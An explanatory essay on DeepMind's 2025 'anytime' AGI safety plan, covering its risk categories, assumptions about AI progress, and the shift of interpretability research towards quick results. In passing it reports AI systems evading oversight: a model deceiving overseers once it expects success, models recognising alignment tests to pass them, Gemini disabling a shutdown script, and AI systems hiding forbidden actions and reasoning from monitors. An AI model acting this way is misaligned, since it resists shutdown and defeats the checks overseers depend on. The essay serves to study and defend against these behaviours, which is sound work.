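# Anytime safety plans for AI: measures that can be put in place before lasting solutions exist

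## What is an "anytime" safety plan?

An "anytime" safety plan is a set of measures against serious harm from artificial intelligence that a developer could put in place at short notice, with the methods it already uses to build its systems. The name comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), a paper that researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in April 2025. The paper's announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* by Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. A "measure" here is anything a developer does to lower a risk; researchers in the field usually call it a "mitigation". Most measures apply at a particular stage of making or running a model, so the idea is hard to follow without knowing the stages.

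### How a developer makes and serves a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its core is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called model weights. The weights start out random, and training consists of adjusting them.

The first and longest stage of training is usually pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make the actual next word or piece more probable. After training on trillions of words, the network can continue almost any text and has learned a good deal about programming, law and biology, including some things a developer might not want it to learn. It does not yet consistently answer questions or decline to answer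 them.

Those habits come from post-training. The developer trains the network on examples of good answers, then has people or other models rate its outputs and trains it further to make highly rated behaviour more likely. A developer can add to post-training without retraining the network from scratch, which matters for safety measures that are needed quickly.

Testing is the next stage, though in practice it runs alongside the others. The developer measures what the model can do, including anything dangerous, and has people or programs try to defeat its safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. In the last stage, deployment, the model runs on servers that the developer owns or rents. Users send requests and get outputs back through an app or a programming interface. The developer can place other software between the users and the model, such as a monitor that checks requests and outputs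 for signs of harm. The sequence from pretraining to deployment is called the development pipeline.

Users normally have no access to a model's weights. Someone who obtained them could run the model on other machines, with no monitor and no account to suspend, and could also train it further. Shah and colleagues point out that a little extra training is often enough to remove a model's safeguards. A thief with a copy of the weights therefore escapes most of the other measures. Some developers publish their weights, and for those models, measures that depend on the developer's own servers are unavailable from the start.

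### Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks

Shah and colleagues sort the dangers of AI by who, if anyone, intends to do wrong, rather than by the kind of damage (such as cyberattacks, epidemics or loss of human control), because intent determines which measures are likely to help.

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. For example, a hacker might use a model to help attack critical infrastructure.

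Misalignment occurs when an AI system knowingly acts against what its developer intended. Dragan and colleagues give the example of a system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats other people already hold. "Knowingly" has a broad technical meaning here. Shah and colleagues count a harmful output as misaligned if the reason for it lies in the system or its training and the system could in principle predict that reason, even if it could not put it into words. A bias that researchers can detect only by examining the network's internal activity would still qualify. Misalignment therefore covers much more than deception or plotting, though they worry most about a system that pursues a long-term goal of its own and behaves well under examination in order to keep that goal.

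A mistake, which the announcement calls an "accident", is by contrast harm that the system did not know it would cause. An AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and black out a region because nobody had told it that the line needed maintenance. Whether a harm counts as a mistake or as misalignment depends on the information available to the system. Shah and colleagues imagine a system telling a joke about death, which would ordinarily be funny, to a user who is at a funeral. If the system had no way of knowing about the funeral, the joke was a mistake.

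Structural risks arise among many people, organisations and AI systems at once, so correcting any one of them would not prevent the harm. For example, societies might hand political and economic decisions to AI systems one after another, each time for a sensible local reason, and find after some years that people are no longer in control.

The four areas overlap, and Shah and colleagues do not present them as exhaustive. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company, combining misalignment and misuse. In *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) called the scheme "kind of a taxonomy of fault" and gave an example that fits it badly, in which a person defers to an AI adviser a little more each month and has less and less control over their own life. Nobody misused anything, the adviser did what its user wanted, and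 no advice was wrong. The DeepMind scheme would put this under structural risks, even though it involves only one person and one system. The objection seems fair, but it matters little for the scheme's purpose, which is to group dangers that call for similar measures.

### What "anytime" means

Shah and colleagues define "anytime" in passing, in slightly different terms each time. In their summary, they want it to be possible "to quickly implement the mitigations if it becomes necessary", so they concentrate on measures that a developer can easily apply to the current pipeline. Later they describe an anytime approach as one "that could be put into place at any point", and later still they contrast it with foundational research that might take many years to produce results but could make systems safer in the end. Samuel Albanie, a co-author who worked mainly on the paper's assumptions, gave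 the plainest definition in an interview with Filan (2025), *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, where he described strategies that a developer could put into practice "at relatively short notice". Shah and colleagues want such measures because nobody knows when very capable systems will arrive, and they thought 2030 plausible.

These formulations conflate two properties, but a measure can have one without the other. A measure is ready now if the technique exists and works on today's models. It is quick to switch on if little time passes between the developer's decision to use it and the point when it works in practice. That interval is the measure's lead time.

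Training a model to refuse harmful requests has both properties, at least in its basic form, and developers already do it as a routine part of post-training. Protecting the weights, by contrast, could take a long time even if a company knows exactly what to do. Shah and colleagues want to limit the number of people who can access the weights on their own, and the techniques for this come largely from ordinary computer security. But researchers work with the weights every day, so the company first has to build interfaces through which they can do their usual work, and then make those interfaces hard to break.

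A measure could also be quick to apply but not yet technically possible. One example is deleting a dangerous skill from a finished model while leaving the rest intact, usually called unlearning. A developer could do this at the end of post-training, and it might take very little time. Shah and colleagues list unlearning among their measures against misuse, but concede that it "has so far remained elusive technically".

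So a good part of what the 2025 paper covers is not available at any time in the everyday sense. The paper leaves room for this by describing its approach as one that "aims to be" anytime. It may be best to read the word as a rule for preferring research whose results would fit into the current pipeline, so that whatever has been finished when the need arises can go straight in. Whether a given measure would go in quickly has to be checked separately for each one.

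### Anytime algorithms

The word has an older meaning in computer science. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) studied machines that must decide what to do before some event occurs, when the time available varies from case to case. Their example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and somebody behind it puts objects down at irregular intervals. The robot must identify each object and act on it after it comes into view and before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses the image, the more likely it is to identify the object correctly, but a correct answer is useless once the object has dropped off the end.

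Consider how the value of the robot's answer depends on the time δ it has spent thinking. A conventional procedure delivers everything at the end. If it needs a time τ to finish, its answer is worth

- 0 for δ < τ, and
- some fixed amount *k* for δ ≥ τ.

If the object arrives just before τ, all of that work is lost. Dean and Boddy proposed using procedures whose value rises as δ grows, typically quickly at first and then more slowly. They called these anytime algorithms and identified two distinguishing features: the algorithms return an answer whenever they are stopped, and their answers improve with time in a well-behaved way. Many numerical approximation methods already worked like this, as did game-playing programs that look one move further ahead for as long as time allows. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) later described anytime algorithms as suited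 to problems where computing the best possible answer is either infeasible or not worthwhile.

Dean and Boddy accepted that a conventional, all-or-nothing procedure works well when the time available hardly varies and the designer has tuned the procedure to fit it. The reason to use an anytime algorithm is that the deadline is not known in advance.

Shah and colleagues define "anytime" without reference to these algorithms, so the two uses may be unrelated, but the comparison is still helpful. A developer that does not know when dangerous systems will arrive is in a similar position to the robot, and research that yields nothing until it is complete will help only if it is finished before the deadline. An anytime plan should give the developer something usable whenever the deadline comes, and something better if it comes later.

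The comparison also helps with the two properties above, because Dean and Boddy distinguished thinking time from reaction time. Their robot might only have to push a button to send an object into the right bin, which takes negligible time. Or it might have to grasp the object and assemble it with others, in which case it has to stop thinking sooner to leave time to act. Most of their analysis assumes that reacting takes no time, but a company can't assume this if it has to rebuild the way its staff access the weights.

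The analogy fails in three ways. The object on the belt gets no harder to recognise while the robot works on it, but AI models keep improving while safety researchers work, and Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become more difficult as the gap between a system and its overseers widens. A safety plan can therefore improve every year and still fall behind the models. A weak answer also does less harm in the robot's case, because Dean and Boddy add up the results over many objects, so a poor guess about one of them lowers the total only a little. With harms on the scale that the DeepMind paper addresses, a single failure might determine the whole outcome, and a half-finished set of measures might be worth very little. Finally, Dean and Boddy assume a curve for their algorithms that shows how results improve with time, but nobody can yet draw one for a safety plan to show how much protection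 each further year of work would add.

### What the 2025 paper covers

The paper deals only with severe harm, meaning incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity. Shah and colleagues say society should set the exact threshold. They place a fatal self-driving car crash below it, since fatal crashes already happen regularly with human drivers, and a disaster that permanently destroyed humanity plainly above it.

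They describe the kind of system they have in mind using a level from an earlier scheme for grading AI. "Exceptional AGI" matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Daniel Filan objected in the interview that a person can get ahead of 99% of humanity at juggling just by learning the basics. Albanie answered that "skilled" limits the comparison to people who have the skill in question, such as fluent, literate English speakers for writing in English, or perhaps people who can already keep three balls in the air for juggling. The level is illustrative, since different dangers depend on different abilities and need not all appear together. They leave superintelligence, meaning systems far beyond any human, for later work, along with the possibility that a system's goals might drift as it reasons.

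The paper covers two of the four areas of risk, misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and releasing a system in stages, to keep these from growing into severe harm in most settings. They set aside structural risks because these often call for new norms or institutions, which a single company cannot supply. They also leave out government and industry rules, but consider them at least as important as the technical work because, if only one developer protects its models, an attacker can use another's.

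They describe the approach as "exploratory" and the paper as a research agenda, "a roadmap rather than a solution". Critics have disputed whether that amounts to a plan. Filan's first reaction was that most of it seemed "pretty normal stuff" to anyone who knew the field, and Albanie replied that a lack of novelty might be a sign of the field's maturity. The lack of novelty also roughly follows from the definition, since measures chosen to fit the present pipeline will look familiar to the people who work on it.

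## Why prepare measures before lasting solutions exist?

Companies usually fix the faults of a new technology after people encounter them. They release a product in stages, watch how people use it, collect incident reports, and add stricter safeguards where problems appear. Shah and colleagues call this "observe and mitigate" and think it should account for most safety progress on many risks, because premature restrictions can do more harm than good. They cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

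Learning from incidents works only if people can tolerate the first one, and when the harm is severe, they can't. During the Manhattan Project, some scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. They had to rule this out by calculation, because testing a weapon could have caused the ignition they feared.

Developers that act early have to design measures for abilities that no model has yet, and some of those measures will turn out to be unworkable or unnecessary. But if they wait for conclusive evidence, it may come from a catastrophe. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, a term they take from the first International AI Safety Report.

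### Acting on some risks and deferring others

The paper's solution is to divide risks by how foreseeable the underlying abilities are. If current trends could plausibly produce a dangerous ability within the next few generations of models, the developer should start work on measures now. If nobody can yet say how the ability would arise, the developer should wait, because the worry may prove unfounded and measures are much easier to design once the ability's origin is clear. Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, discussed his team's planning in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025. According to the transcript, *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, the team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, depending on the work.

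Shah and colleagues keep a good deal within scope, including AI agents, AI systems that do the same kind of AI research as people, and systems with concepts that people struggle to understand. They defer four main things:

- Superintelligence, because it would probably bring dangers that nobody has thought of yet.
- AI systems that improve themselves by editing their own weights.
- The question of what to do if AI speeds up research on capabilities much more than research on safety.
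- Goal drift, in which a system's aims change while it is in use.

Goal drift could occur even though a model's weights normally stay fixed after training, because the model can reason at length and everything it has read and written during a task affects what it does next. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that reasons well enough to revise its basic concepts. A goal framed in the old concepts might then have no clear meaning in the new ones. Similarly, a person who swore to appease the local ghosts and then stopped believing in ghosts would have to decide what the oath now required. Training that gave the system a good goal could therefore still fail to protect people.

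Anyone who puts off addressing a risk is betting that evidence about it will arrive before the harm does. Whether that bet is reasonable depends on how AI develops, and Shah and colleagues set out five assumptions about this.

### Present methods, no human ceiling and uncertain dates

They assume that developers will go on building frontier models in roughly the present way, through learning and search, with growing amounts of computing power and data and steadily better algorithms. Safety teams can then design measures to fit models built this way. The assumption is loosely defined. Albanie told Filan that it would still hold if developers replaced the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, but not if they made AI by uploading human brains. The evidence for the assumption is mostly trends. The computing power used for training had grown about fourfold a year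 for 14 years, and better algorithms had the same effect as doubling that power every eight months, on top of the actual growth.

If progress with present methods stalled, much of the safety work would lose its relevance, but there would also be much less danger. It would be worse if a new method replaced them, because dangerous systems might then be built in ways that the measures do not fit. Shah and colleagues say they would have to reconsider their whole approach in that case.

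Zvi Mowshowitz identifies a related sixth assumption, that dangerous abilities will appear in frontier models built by large, centralised developers. If these abilities came instead from combining several easily copied components, safeguards on one component would achieve little, because an attacker could rebuild it without them.

The "no human ceiling" assumption is that AI will not stop improving when it matches the best people. Chess programs passed that point long ago. In 2024 the best had a rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882, which gives the program an expected score of 98.8%. Shah and colleagues found no principled argument that other skills would be different. If they are right, people can't supervise such systems unaided, so the plan depends on amplified oversight, which uses AI systems to help people judge outputs they could not judge alone. If they are wrong, the developer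 has made the fairly minor mistake of building expensive help that overseers didn't need.

The third assumption is that nobody knows when all this will happen, and forecasts are unstable. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that by 2061 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2022 survey the date was 2060, and in the 2023 survey it was 2047. An older analysis of 95 predictions, which Shah and colleagues also cite, found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. If everyone knew that dangerous systems were thirty years away, it would be better to work on slower, more thorough research than on anytime measures.

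### A worked example with invented numbers

The following numbers are made up, and serve only to show how the choice depends on the arrival date. Suppose that a dangerous AI system will arrive at some unknown time, and that without any protection it has a 20% chance of causing severe harm. A developer has a fixed safety budget and three ways to spend it:

- Quick measures only. They will be ready in time whatever happens, and cut the chance of harm to 10%.
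- A slow solution only. It does nothing for eight years and then cuts the chance of harm to 1%.
- An even split. The quick measures are weaker and cut the chance to 12%. The slow solution has a 60% chance of being ready after eight years, and if it is, the risk falls to 1%.

Let *p* be the probability that the system arrives within eight years. The quick measures leave a risk of 10% regardless of *p*. The slow solution leaves 20% if the system comes early and 1% if it comes late, for an average of 20*p* + (1 − *p*) per cent. The split leaves 12% if the system comes early and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 12 = 5.4% if it comes late, for an average of 12*p* + 5.4(1 − *p*) per cent.

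| Chance of arrival within eight years | Quick measures only | Slow solution only | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| 60% | 10% | 12.4% | 9.4% |
| 80% | 10% | 16.2% | 10.7% |

Each strategy is best in one row. The split is best when *p* is between about 35% and 70%, roughly where someone who takes both early and late dates seriously might put it. Albanie similarly described DeepMind's approach as a varied portfolio that would narrow if progress accelerated.

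The result depends heavily on how well the quick measures work. If they cut the risk only to 15%, spending everything on them is better than the slow solution only when *p* is above about 74%. The example also assumes that the quick measures work equally well on early and late systems, although later ones will probably be more capable and harder to contain. So an uncertain date justifies some spending on quick measures, but how much depends on evidence about how well they work.

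### Acceleration

AI systems that do AI research could produce better AI systems, which would then do the research faster still. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that this loop will run away, and they use a simple growth model to show what it would take. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *I* the effort going into research. The model is:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *I*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

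Here *θ* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra effort helps, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *c*. Research effort then rises in proportion to the software, so *I* = *cA*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). If *λ* is larger than *β*, each improvement raises the growth rate, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If *λ* is smaller, progress slows.

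The outcome therefore depends on whether the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is above or below 1. The best data come from computer chess, where economists estimated *r* at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be on either side of 1. In several other fields, the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also exaggerates growth because it leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and understates it because it holds the number of computers fixed.

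Under this assumption, the safety plan also requires that work on measures be able to speed up. Shah told Wiblin that it probably could, because most of the alignment research he has in mind closely resembles capabilities research, so the same AI systems should help with both if the company is willing to pay for the computing power. He was less hopeful about governance, which needs different skills and whose practitioners may not want to hand their work to AI. If the runaway loop never happens, the developer has more time than it planned for.

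Mowshowitz is uneasy about the whole idea. He reads the plan as ultimately relying on future AI systems to do people's "alignment homework", which he thinks requires extremely trustworthy systems to begin with. Shah, in *rohinmshah's Shortform*, rejected that kind of description of DeepMind's approach and compared using AI systems as researchers to hiring. A manager wants capable recruits and has to guard against those whose work only looks good, but nobody would say that the manager's plan is "to hire people". The comparison is fair for modest delegation, but it is weaker if AI eventually does the vast majority of the intellectual work on safety, as Shah and colleagues expect.

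### Approximate continuity

The last assumption, approximate continuity, is that general AI ability rises without large jumps relative to computing power, data and research effort. It doesn't limit how fast ability rises in calendar time, so a runaway loop would fit the assumption if the extra progress came from a matching increase in research.

If it holds, a developer can test measures on today's models, correct mistakes on slightly stronger ones, and leave distant risks for later. If it fails, tests on one model may tell the developer little about the next, and a deferred risk could arrive with no measures ready. Shah and colleagues can tolerate a sudden gain under three conditions:

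- It is not too large. A model should not go in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably, since the harms they worry about mostly require a complex plan to succeed from start to finish.
- It is not too frequent. A company can mount an emergency effort for an occasional surprise, but not for a constant stream of them.
- It is not too general. A model that suddenly excels at one thing will probably still be held back by its other weaknesses.

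History gives some support for expecting gradual progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes a search for single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress. Such jumps seemed rare in technology generally, and the researchers had verified only about five. For AI, Shah and colleagues cite work showing that models' scores on broad tests could be predicted to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. Scores on single tasks are more erratic, but they found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to over 90% correct, and their two examples both involved a roughly tenfold increase in computing power.

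Some apparent jumps in capability come from how researchers score models. Suppose an answer has ten parts and earns a mark only if all ten are right. A model that gets each part right 80% of the time earns the mark about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), while one that gets each part right 95% of the time earns it about 60% of the time. The score can therefore jump even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. Shah and colleagues concede that this is only partly reassuring, because a complete answer is often what matters in practice, including to an attacker. They also note that someone outside the company might discover a new way of prompting a model that suddenly makes it much more capable after safety testing has ended.

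### How the assumptions look in late 2026

The strongest new evidence concerns the acceleration of AI development. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks investigating inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It examined internal data, interviewed about fifteen employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers were confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

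The size of the effect is quite uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for that gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

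Even a true doubling would not show that the runaway loop has begun, because a better tool can raise the pace once and leave it there. Shah gave Wiblin the example of chip design, where engineers went from drawing circuits by hand to using design software without setting off explosive growth. He thought that most AI assistance was still of this kind and that the step from the first automated researchers to a full explosion would take years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes more seriously the possibility that the acceleration compounds, in which case a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether the pace keeps rising as the models improve would distinguish the two cases. The doubling matters for safety planning either way, because work on a measure that takes a year to build must now start when the danger is about two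 years away at the old pace of progress.

The assumption that AI progress is continuous has held up reasonably well on broad measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That beat the trend, but five points is only about four months of progress at the earlier rate. However, the assumption is about progress relative to computing power and research effort, and the index measures neither.

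Foreseeing a danger also requires people to agree on whether the warning signs have appeared. Smooth progress gives a developer time to react only if it recognises those signs. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

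### ARC-AGI and the decision to defer goal drift

One of the deferrals has not held up well. Shah and colleagues set goal drift aside because models seemed poor at learning something new on the spot. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that transforms a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Its designers meant it to be easy for people and hard for AI.

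The second version of the ARC-AGI test is no longer hard for AI. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), by Chollet and colleagues, reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on it. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with interactive environments that the player has to explore. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve all of them and frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard set-up, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). This looks like a sudden gain, though it took place over several model releases and on one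 kind of task.

These scores do not show that any model's goals have drifted. The player's aim in an ARC environment is to finish it, and nobody scores whether the model's goals have changed afterwards. Working out the rules of a small game is also much easier than rebuilding the concepts one's goals depend on. Shah and colleagues had another reason for the deferral, which is that current network designs give up some capacity for long step-by-step reasoning so that developers can train them efficiently. The results do not settle whether that reason holds.

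But they also said that developers should keep monitoring how well models learn on the spot, to notice when goal drift became more plausible. By that standard, it is time to reconsider goal drift. Mowshowitz suspected in 2025 that deferring the subject was already a mistake, and the case for deferring it is weaker now.

### Can smooth progress bring sudden danger?

Mowshowitz broadly accepts the first four assumptions but calls the fifth "scary as all hell", partly because he expects more jumps in ability like those he saw between GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Under the LessWrong copy of his post, a commenter who appears to be one of the paper's authors replied that the approach could handle larger jumps than those. The commenter added that a new release can look abrupt to users even when its developer has watched the model improve gradually, but admitted that the assumption might still be wrong.

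His other point, that behaviour can change suddenly even when ability rises smoothly, is harder to answer. A model might deceive its overseers only if it expected to get away with it more often than not. As its chance of success climbs from 10% to 40%, the risk grows, but its overseers see only honest behaviour. At 51% it starts trying to deceive them, although its ability has barely improved since the last test.

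Albanie's interview with Filan covers some of the same ground, though it took place around the paper's release and was not a reply to Mowshowitz. Filan asked how anyone could test and correct a plan if research sped up until new measures were due every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie answered that the company would keep measuring its models' research ability and maintain a safety buffer, an amount of further progress over which it expected its current measures to hold. The checks would become more frequent as progress accelerated, and AI systems would do much of the work. If the company could not be confident enough in that arrangement, development would have to stop. This answer is sensible about speed but helps less with the deceptive model in the example, whose ability would look unremarkable on every measurement.

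Shah came closer to Mowshowitz's view when Wiblin asked whether the next model might be far more capable, or far more "evil", than anyone expected. He thought a surprise in capability was unlikely, but that a model's tendency to misbehave could change a lot between versions, because small changes in post-training can have big effects on it. A developer whose safety argument relies on good behaviour therefore has to test for it again before each release. At the time, DeepMind's tests of this kind dealt mostly with present-day harms, such as whether a model would help write a suicide note.

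Approximate continuity is thus a much better guide to what the next model can do than to what it will do. Fresh tests help predict what it will do, but not if the model behaves well only while it is being tested. Mowshowitz also wants a plan in case continuity fails outright and an experiment produces a huge jump. As he reads it, DeepMind's present answer is to press a "big red alarm button". Somebody would still have to decide beforehand who may press it and what happens next, because once the jump happened there would be little time and strong pressure to carry on.

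## How does this differ from long-horizon research?

Long-horizon research is the slower, foundational work that Shah and colleagues contrast with anytime measures. They think it is worth funding but leave it out of their plan because it may not be ready in time.

The most obvious difference is that anytime measures become usable sooner. A developer can run an imperfect monitor this month and replace it with a better one next year. Long-horizon research might instead try to prove that a system is safe, and an unfinished proof gives no protection, although the attempt may produce ideas that help elsewhere.

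Long-horizon research could give much stronger assurance. A theorem would cover every case that satisfies its assumptions, whereas quick measures rely on tests, which cover only what somebody thought to try. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), a proposal for aligning early AGI systems by trial and error, includes an exercise in which researchers deliberately build a misaligned model and try to get it past the company's checks. If they succeed, the checks need improvement. If they fail, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because they can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

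Quick measures also depend more on current training methods, whereas a theory about goal-directed systems in general would still apply if those methods changed. But that advantage is hard to count on, because researchers can't easily tell in advance which results will carry over to a new kind of AI.

Progress is easier to measure in anytime safety work than in long-horizon research. A team building a monitor can count how many simulated attacks the monitor catches on a current model and compare the figure with last month's. Researchers working on a theory rely mostly on their own judgement, and may spend years on an idea before learning it was wrong. Managers who have to justify a budget will tend to prefer the monitor, even when the theory would be worth more.

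### Agent foundations, the science of deep learning and formal methods

Shah and colleagues name these three fields as worthwhile long-term bets, but do not explain them.

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of systems that have goals and act on them. One of its problems is how to design a capable agent that lets people switch it off, which Soares and colleagues examined in *Corrigibility* (2015). Suppose an agent scores 10 for finishing its task and *s* if somebody shuts it down first. The agent does better by disabling the switch if *s* is below 10, and by getting itself shut down if *s* is above 10. Setting *s* to exactly 10 removes both incentives, but then the agent has no reason to repair a broken switch or to give one to a successor it builds. A solution would specify an agent that stays correctable however capable it becomes and whatever method produced it. Developers would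 still have to find a way to train a network to meet that specification.

Researchers in the science of deep learning try to explain why training produces the networks it does. They can predict fairly well how much better a larger network will be at predicting text, but not which habits it will learn. Suppose a model trains on tasks where honest work and work that merely looks good to the rater earn the same reward. No existing theory can reliably predict which of the two the model will learn to do. If the field succeeded, a developer could predict what goals a training run was likely to produce, and change the data before the run if it didn't want those goals. Anthropic bases its trial-and-error proposal partly on the premise that nobody will be able to do this in the short term.

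Formal methods are techniques for proving mathematically that software meets a specification. Engineers already use them on some operating systems and compilers. For a neural network, the simplest version tracks ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose one unit of the network computes max(0, 2*x* − *y*), where *x* and *y* each lie between 0 and 1. Then 2*x* − *y* lies between −1 and 2, so the output lies between 0 and 2 for every input, including untested ones. Repeating this through all the layers gives a guaranteed range for the final output. But the ranges tend to widen at each layer, because the method ignores how the units' values are related, and in a very large network they become too wide to be useful. If this research succeeds, a developer could prove that a model never produces certain outputs or, more modestly, that the software around it never gives it access to its own weights.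 AI systems have become good at writing proofs that a computer can check, which removes much of the labour. But somebody still has to state mathematically what the system must never do, and there is no obvious way to do that for a rule like "never help anyone make a dangerous virus".

### Interpretability moves towards quick results

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Shah and colleagues listed it in 2025 among the research that could strengthen their other measures. They hoped it might expose a misaligned model that passes every behavioural test, or show whether a model's stated reasons for an answer are the ones it used. They guessed the largest benefits would come from methods reliable enough to base release decisions on. But they called the field "still quite nascent". The methods that inspire the most confidence trace a conclusion back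 to the weights, and these had worked only on toy language models.

DeepMind's own interpretability team had been attempting something very ambitious, which was to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published that December, the team announced that it had turned to problems it could make measurable progress on before AGI arrives. Much of its disappointment concerned a technique called the sparse autoencoder. While a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers, and each number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

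*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *a* is the model's state, each *d* is a pattern, and each *f* is the strength of that pattern. Nearly all the *f*s are zero. Researchers hope each pattern will match something a person can name, such as "this text is in French".

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and graded them by how closely the sum matched *a* for a given number of patterns. The grades improved, but nobody could say how much a better grade mattered in practice. Practical tasks were more informative. The team had expected a classifier built from a few readable patterns to handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly did not. Attempts to use the patterns for unlearning also went poorly. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as signs inside a model of whether it knows any facts about a given person. The team concluded that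 it should have used practical tasks much earlier, and it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

Its main example of the approach it now prefers came from Anthropic. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal state that corresponded to recognising a test, subtracted it while the model ran, and saw the rate rise to roughly 8%. This required only a very incomplete understanding of the network, and sparse autoencoders did not find a better direction than simpler methods.

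Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

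Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now concentrated on work likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that monitors that read a model's written reasoning may be getting less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason was that AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these incidents needed to be explained. The team's tools include a natural language autoencoder, which trains Claude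 to turn its internal activity into readable text. Lindsey does not consider monitors of this kind reliable enough yet to be the main defence.

Interpretability is now much closer to an anytime measure than it was in early 2025. The drawback is that fewer people are working towards the method Shah and colleagues valued most, one that could settle whether to release a model. Nobody has shown that such a method is impossible, and the DeepMind team accepts that more time and investment might produce one.

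### Other plans for short notice

Like DeepMind, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, has planned for the possibility that dangerous systems arrive soon. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), he deliberately assumed that safety research would produce no major breakthroughs in time. He concluded that, at a minimum, a developer must keep its model weights secure and ensure that the first AI system to speed up alignment research significantly is not secretly working against it.

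Hobbhahn divided the necessary work into two layers. The first contains the work he thought most important, such as keeping models' written reasoning honest and readable, improving monitors and tightening security. The second contains interpretability and other longer-running alignment research. This ordering matched the labs' later shift quite well, but the evidence Lindsey cites is a problem for the first layer. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, the plan loses one of its easiest safeguards to use, and the interpretability tools in the second layer become more urgent.

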